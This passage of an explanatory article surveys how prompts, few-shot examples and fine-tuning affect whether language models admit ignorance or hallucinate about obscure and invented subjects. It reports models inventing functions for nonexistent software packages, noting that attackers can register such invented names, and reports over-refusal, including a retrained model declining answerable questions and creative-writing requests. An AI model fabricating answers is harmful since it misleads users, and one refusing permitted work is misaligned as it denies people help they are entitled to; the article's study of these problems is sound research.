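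The wording of the instruction mattered too. Of three versions tried on a smaller set of questions, half of them answerable, the one that told the model to reply "IDK" if it did not know the answer gave the lowest overall accuracy for all three models on all three question sets. On SQuAD, Flan-T5 scored 60.5% with that version and 85.0% with the version that referred to the passage. When the prompt includes a passage, "can't be answered from this text" may be a clearer condition for the model than "you don't know". A closed-book prompt has no text to refer to, so the less effective "IDK" wording is the natural choice there.

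### Invented names answered with a question mark

People had tried to prompt models into admitting ignorance before this experiment. Willison shared one such attempt in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*. A user called rictic had instructed GPT-3 to answer questions about things that really happened and to reply "yo be real" to nonsense.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, pointed out that people might also say "yo be real" to a sensible question if nobody could be expected to know the answer. He changed the prompt to allow two ways of declining, "yo be real" for nonsense and "I don't know" for meaningful questions that GPT-3 could not answer. He also added three examples. The distinction is similar to the one between a violinist who never existed and a real one the model has not learned about.

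A well-known prompt from a guide to prompt writing, which JR Academy's *Factuality* reprints, relies on examples alone. Two of its four example questions, about what an atom is and how many moons Mars has, come with correct answers. The other two, about "Alvan Muntz" and "Kozar-09", are answered with only a question mark. The prompt then asks who Neto Beto Roberto is, and the model replies with a question mark. The guide's writer made up the name, counts the reply as correct, and suggests changing the question to see if the prompt still works.

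JR Academy's commentary says the example shows that such a demonstration teaches the model to decline rather than fabricate. One reply can't show that, because even a prompt that worked only one time in twenty would sometimes succeed in a single trial. There is also no trial without the question marks, so we can't rule out that the model would have declined anyway.

A model could also follow the examples by using an easier rule, declining every question about a person, because the only other question that begins with "Who is" has a question mark as its answer. Using the same prompt to ask who Marie Curie was would show whether the model does this. A fairer test would use many questions, half of them about people the model knows, and compare the results with those from a version of the prompt whose examples all have answers.

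### Obscure entities that exist

Current models often abstain without being shown how, but some do so far more often than others. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) drew entities at random from the Wikidata knowledge base and asked 25 models for a short overview of each, including three particular facts. The prompts contained no solved examples. An automatic filter classified each reply as an abstention, a description of the right entity, or a hallucination about something else.

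They report hallucinations as a share of the replies that were not abstentions. The table shows them as a percentage of all questions, so the three columns add up to 100 apart from rounding.

| Model | Abstained | Described the wrong thing | Described the right entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 | 7 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 50 | 4 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 11 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37 | 7 | 57 |
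| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 7 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 14 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 26 | 72 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56 | 22 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 30 | 39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 59 | 39 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B described the right entity equally often, but Llama abstained on many questions where Gemma gave a false description, so its abstentions seem useful. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions, which Robertson and colleagues consider too many. They may be right, but all the entities were real and the study did not test what the models would have answered if forced, so we cannot tell which abstentions were needless.

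The last column also overstates the models' knowledge. A description can be of the right person and still contain errors, and about 40% of the replies from the stronger models had one requested fact wrong or missing. The filter's verdicts matched those of human judges 79% of the time. All the models date from August 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

More recent figures on recall of obscure facts do not count abstentions separately. In August 2026, *Blind Men and the Elephant* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 2.8% of its closed-book questions and Claude Opus 4.8 on 5.4%, compared with 74.3% for the small Gemma 4 E2B. A reply failed if it contained an incorrect answer or none of the accepted ones, so a failure could be a fabrication or an honest "I don't know". Because the largest models failed so rarely, a test of their abstention would need much more obscure questions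 or invented subjects.

Errors can accumulate if a model seldom stops answering. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, extracted models' knowledge of ancient Babylon by asking about one entity, then about each new entity in the replies. GPT-4.1 mini ran out of new entities after about 1,670. Llama 4 Scout was still producing them after 96 hours, having named 440,000 entities and made 2.5 million statements, most of them hallucinated. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that repetitive or overlong output was partly responsible. They did not measure abstention, so this result is only indirect evidence that the model fails to abstain when it lacks knowledge.

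### Software packages that do not exist

The clearest recent figures on invented subjects come from computer code. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that no one could fulfill. Some asked for a mathematically impossible algorithm, and others named a package (a reusable piece of software) that nobody had published. They sent the requests to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, again without solved examples.

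The models answered 54% of the requests with code that had no real basis and refused 31%. For the remaining 15%, they gave a sound answer, for example by correcting a misspelled name. When the request named a nonexistent package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, they made up its functions 94% of the time. The rate was 87% for Rust packages, 63% for Python modules and 33% for parts of Java.

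One of the invented packages was dotenv-vault-lite. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, gave installation instructions, several options and a security tip for it, and 16 of the 17 models made the same kind of error. The name follows its registry's conventions, much as "Barnabás Köveskáli" fits a list of Hungarian musicians. Such false answers also create a security risk, since an attacker can register a package under a name that models invent.

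Larger models were much better at recognizing impossible algorithms, with the error rate falling from 84% in the smallest group to 32% in the largest. But the largest models still failed 85% of the time on prompts about nonexistent npm and Rust packages. MiniMax-M3, the best model overall, failed on half of those package prompts. It also used up its entire output allowance without answering on 28 of the 361 prompts, including 8 that had a solution.

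Dasu and colleagues also included 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled, such as one naming a real package that did the same job. Only one of the 1,547 replies to these was a needless refusal, which suggests that the models could have abstained more often. The evidence is weaker for obscure packages, because the paper does not report how well known the real ones were. A model that rejected unfamiliar names more often might also reject real but little-used packages.

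The phrasing of the request had a considerable effect. Models fabricated code for 64% of requests phrased as routine work on internal documentation, and for 43 to 44% of those phrased as a casual question or a learner's question. Each request appeared in only one phrasing, so the groups contained different tasks, but the ranking of the three phrasings stayed the same after adjusting for the type of task. A list of solved examples arguably also presents the next line as routine work, but no one has tested whether it has the same effect.

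### Training on what the model knows

Developers who can retrain a model do not have to rely on the prompt. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, August 2026) tested the idea that ordinary fine-tuning encourages hallucination because its example answers contain facts the base model never learned, so the model learns to state things it does not know.

Their main method, Recall Rewrite, removes these facts from the training answers:

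1. A stronger model splits each answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
2. The base model answers every question twice, in a few-shot prompt.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it, and no more than two get one that contradicts it.
4. The stronger model rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

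They applied this to about 3,500 conversations and trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on the result. They tested abstention with UnknownBench, which has three parts, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions in FalseQA contain false assumptions, those in NEC contain invented concepts, and those in RefuNQ are real questions with some nouns replaced by nonexistent things. The last column of the table can be calculated from the precision and recall.

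| Question set | Training | Precision | Recall | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | Ordinary | 83.1% | 56.6% | 12% |
| FalseQA | Recall Rewrite | 74.0% | 64.1% | 23% |
| NEC | Ordinary | 79.0% | 43.9% | 12% |
| NEC | Recall Rewrite | 71.4% | 66.3% | 27% |
| RefuNQ | Ordinary | 67.7% | 50.7% | 24% |
| RefuNQ | Recall Rewrite | 62.6% | 79.1% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite made the model abstain more than any other method in the comparison. On RefuNQ, the model declined 28 more of every 100 unanswerable questions, but also 23 more of every 100 answerable ones. On FalseQA, the method added more needless refusals than correct ones, so overall accuracy fell slightly even though F1 rose.

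The benchmark counts a question as answerable if an answer exists, even if the model hasn't learned it. A model of this size probably doesn't know many of the answers, so some of the refusals that count against it may be what a user would want. Results on short biographies of 500 people support this. After ordinary training, the model declined 4 of them, and Wikipedia supported 36% of its claims in the rest. After Recall Rewrite, it declined 252, and the share of supported claims rose to 56%. Becker and colleagues report that almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinarily trained model hallucinated.

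But the number of supported claims also fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, and the retrained model became more cautious even on tasks that require no facts. It refused 30 of the 541 requests in a test of following instructions, mostly requests for creative writing.

A further experiment kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data the same and changed only how many of the remaining factual claims the base model knew. About one in seven training examples was a refusal in every version. When the model knew all the factual claims, it declined 214 of the 500 biographies. When it knew half, it declined 13, and when it knew none, it declined 4. To learn to decline, the model therefore needed training data that combined refusals with factual claims it already knew.

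The answers varied somewhat in length between versions, and the experiment used only one model. If the same held for prompts, "I don't know" examples would work better alongside facts the model knows than alongside obscure ones. Lee and colleagues compared known with unknown examples but did not count abstentions, so this prediction remains untested.

### Instructions and abstaining examples

For a developer who can only change the prompt, the option with the strongest evidence is an instruction telling the model that it may abstain. In the experiment of Slobodkin and colleagues, this instruction produced nearly all of the improvement for two of the three models. It is also short and doesn't require finding a subject outside the model's knowledge.

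The main drawback of abstention is that models decline some questions they would have answered correctly. In Moon's experiments, models abstained far more often when an instruction offered the option, but how likely they were to be right had little effect on whether they abstained. A base model may also ignore the instruction.

Abstaining examples are a natural alternative for base models because they show the exact wording of the reply and break the pattern in which every question has an answer. In the comparison where questions came with passages, making one of the two examples unanswerable produced most of the improvement in the Flan models, but much less of it in OPT-IML. That comparison did not test base models or closed-book questions.

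The number of abstaining examples could influence how often the model abstains. Under the simple theory's counting rule, each added example makes abstention more likely, whatever the question is. Position may matter too, given the recency bias that Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found, so an abstaining example should not always come last. These possible effects are reasons to test several proportions and orders on questions the model can answer, and to count how many it stops answering.

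### Examples of the same entity type

If the only abstaining example concerns an imaginary planet, a model can obey it and still assume that every violinist has a city. An example of the same type as the question removes that way out. The following prompt combines true facts with an empty answer and an abstention, where Tivadar Rónaszegi is another invented violinist:

```
City of death of Jenő Hubay: Budapest
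City of death of Tivadar Rónaszegi: I don't know
City of death of Johanna Martzy: Glarus
City of death of József Lendvay: none
City of death of Béla Babai: Nesconset
City of death of Barnabás Köveskáli:
```

All five examples ask the same question about musicians, so neither the relation nor the type of entity indicates when to abstain. The model would have to use something about the individual names, ideally whether it recognizes them. A brief search found no study that directly tests this argument by comparing abstaining examples of the same type with those of another type.

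The design also takes more work than it seems to, because whether "I don't know" is the right answer depends on the model. If a developer uses a real but obscure violinist and the model can correctly say where he died, the example shows "I don't know" as the answer to a question the model could have answered. The developer can check for this with the recall test of Becker and colleagues, asking the model about each candidate in several wordings and using only those for whom it never gives the correct answer. The developer would have to repeat the check for each new model.

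Another problem with similarity selection is that the nearest five examples will never include an abstention, because an ordinary pool contains only solved questions. The developer would have to add unanswerable questions of every type to the pool or reserve a place in each prompt for one.

### Varied examples

Choosing varied examples instead of similar ones weakens the pull toward one city but leaves in place the assumption that there is a city to name. On its own, this change would probably replace some false cities with others. It could help more when combined with an instruction to abstain when unsure, because the model's best guess would look less certain.

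A developer would also give up part of the accuracy that similar examples often add. Where the pool contains near-copies of the test questions, measured accuracy could fall a lot even if accuracy in real use fell little. A compromise would keep the examples on the same relation but let each answer appear only once. No study has tested this directly either, and the correction for prompt bias can only partly replace it, since that method still produces an answer when the model has not learned the fact.

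### A separate check, or no examples

Another option is to ask the model first whether it has information about the person, and to ask for the city only if it does. REAP's check for empty answers raised its score considerably, which shows that an explicit step can help. But that check mainly tested whether an answer exists, so it is weak evidence that asking about familiarity would help.

A check based on the model's own report would discard some correct answers, since Kimi-K3 was often right about entities it had reported as unknown. It would also let through questions about musicians whom the model recognizes but whose city it has not learned. The check also requires a second request for each question, and its own wording or examples could bias the reply.

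For software, Dasu and colleagues recommend having a program look up the package name in a registry. This check goes beyond a closed-book prompt, and it would miss some cases. In 18% of the fabrications about nonexistent packages and features, the code used only real components, and the falsehood was in a comment, a name or the explanation.

The remaining choice is to leave out the examples. This removes any misleading answers they contain, and for OPT-IML it was clearly the better option when combined with an instruction. But a model may still guess, as in the npm results, where the prompts had no examples to copy. Without examples, base models may also give far fewer correct answers, as GPT-3 did.

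### Strange names or missing knowledge?

A serious objection to demonstrating abstention with invented subjects is that their names often look strange. After seeing "I don't know" next to Kozar-09, a model may learn to decline odd-looking names rather than subjects it knows nothing about. It would then do well on a test full of odd-looking invented names but still make up a city for an unknown person with a common name.

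In Dasu and colleagues' tests, the models accepted only 14% of misspelled names of real packages, but 94% of the invented npm names, which looked normal. They were apparently much better at detecting a visible flaw than at recognizing that a package was unfamiliar. However, a misspelled name also resembles a familiar one, which could have helped the models detect the error.

Other evidence suggests that models can use more than a name's appearance. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found responded to the invented player Wilson Brown, whose name is ordinary. In the biography test, Becker and colleagues' model declined to answer about real people it would otherwise have hallucinated about. Neither result shows that a few examples in a prompt can make a model rely on familiarity, since the first concerns internal signals and the second involves thousands of training examples.

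A test could separate the effect of a name's appearance from the effect of what the model knows about it by varying them independently. Each row below would need many names, and researchers would first have to confirm what the model knows about them.

| Musician in the question | If the model uses the look of the name | If the model uses its knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Known, common name (Miles Davis) | answers | answers |
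| Known, unusual name (Thelonious Monk) | abstains | answers |
| Unknown, common name | answers | abstains |
| Unknown, unusual name (Barnabás Köveskáli) | abstains | abstains |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the explanations. The third row is the harder of the two to build, because any common name probably belongs to a real musician somewhere. Researchers could add an invented instrument, birth year or orchestra to make clear that the name refers to no real person, provided those details look equally ordinary.

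A test can ask two questions about the same person, so that the appearance of the name can't explain why a model answers one and declines the other. If a model knows that Johanna Martzy played the violin but not where she died, it should answer the question about the instrument and decline the one about the city. The test would also need to include other musicians whose city of death the model does know, in case it has learned to decline all questions about cities.

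The most controlled version would teach a model facts about a randomly chosen half of a set of invented musicians and nothing about the rest, so that the names look equally strange in both halves. Given the same abstaining examples in the prompt, a model that relies on knowledge should answer for the musicians it has learned about and decline for the others, while one that relies on how the names look should treat both halves alike. Swapping the halves for a second copy of the model would rule out any remaining chance differences between the two sets of names.
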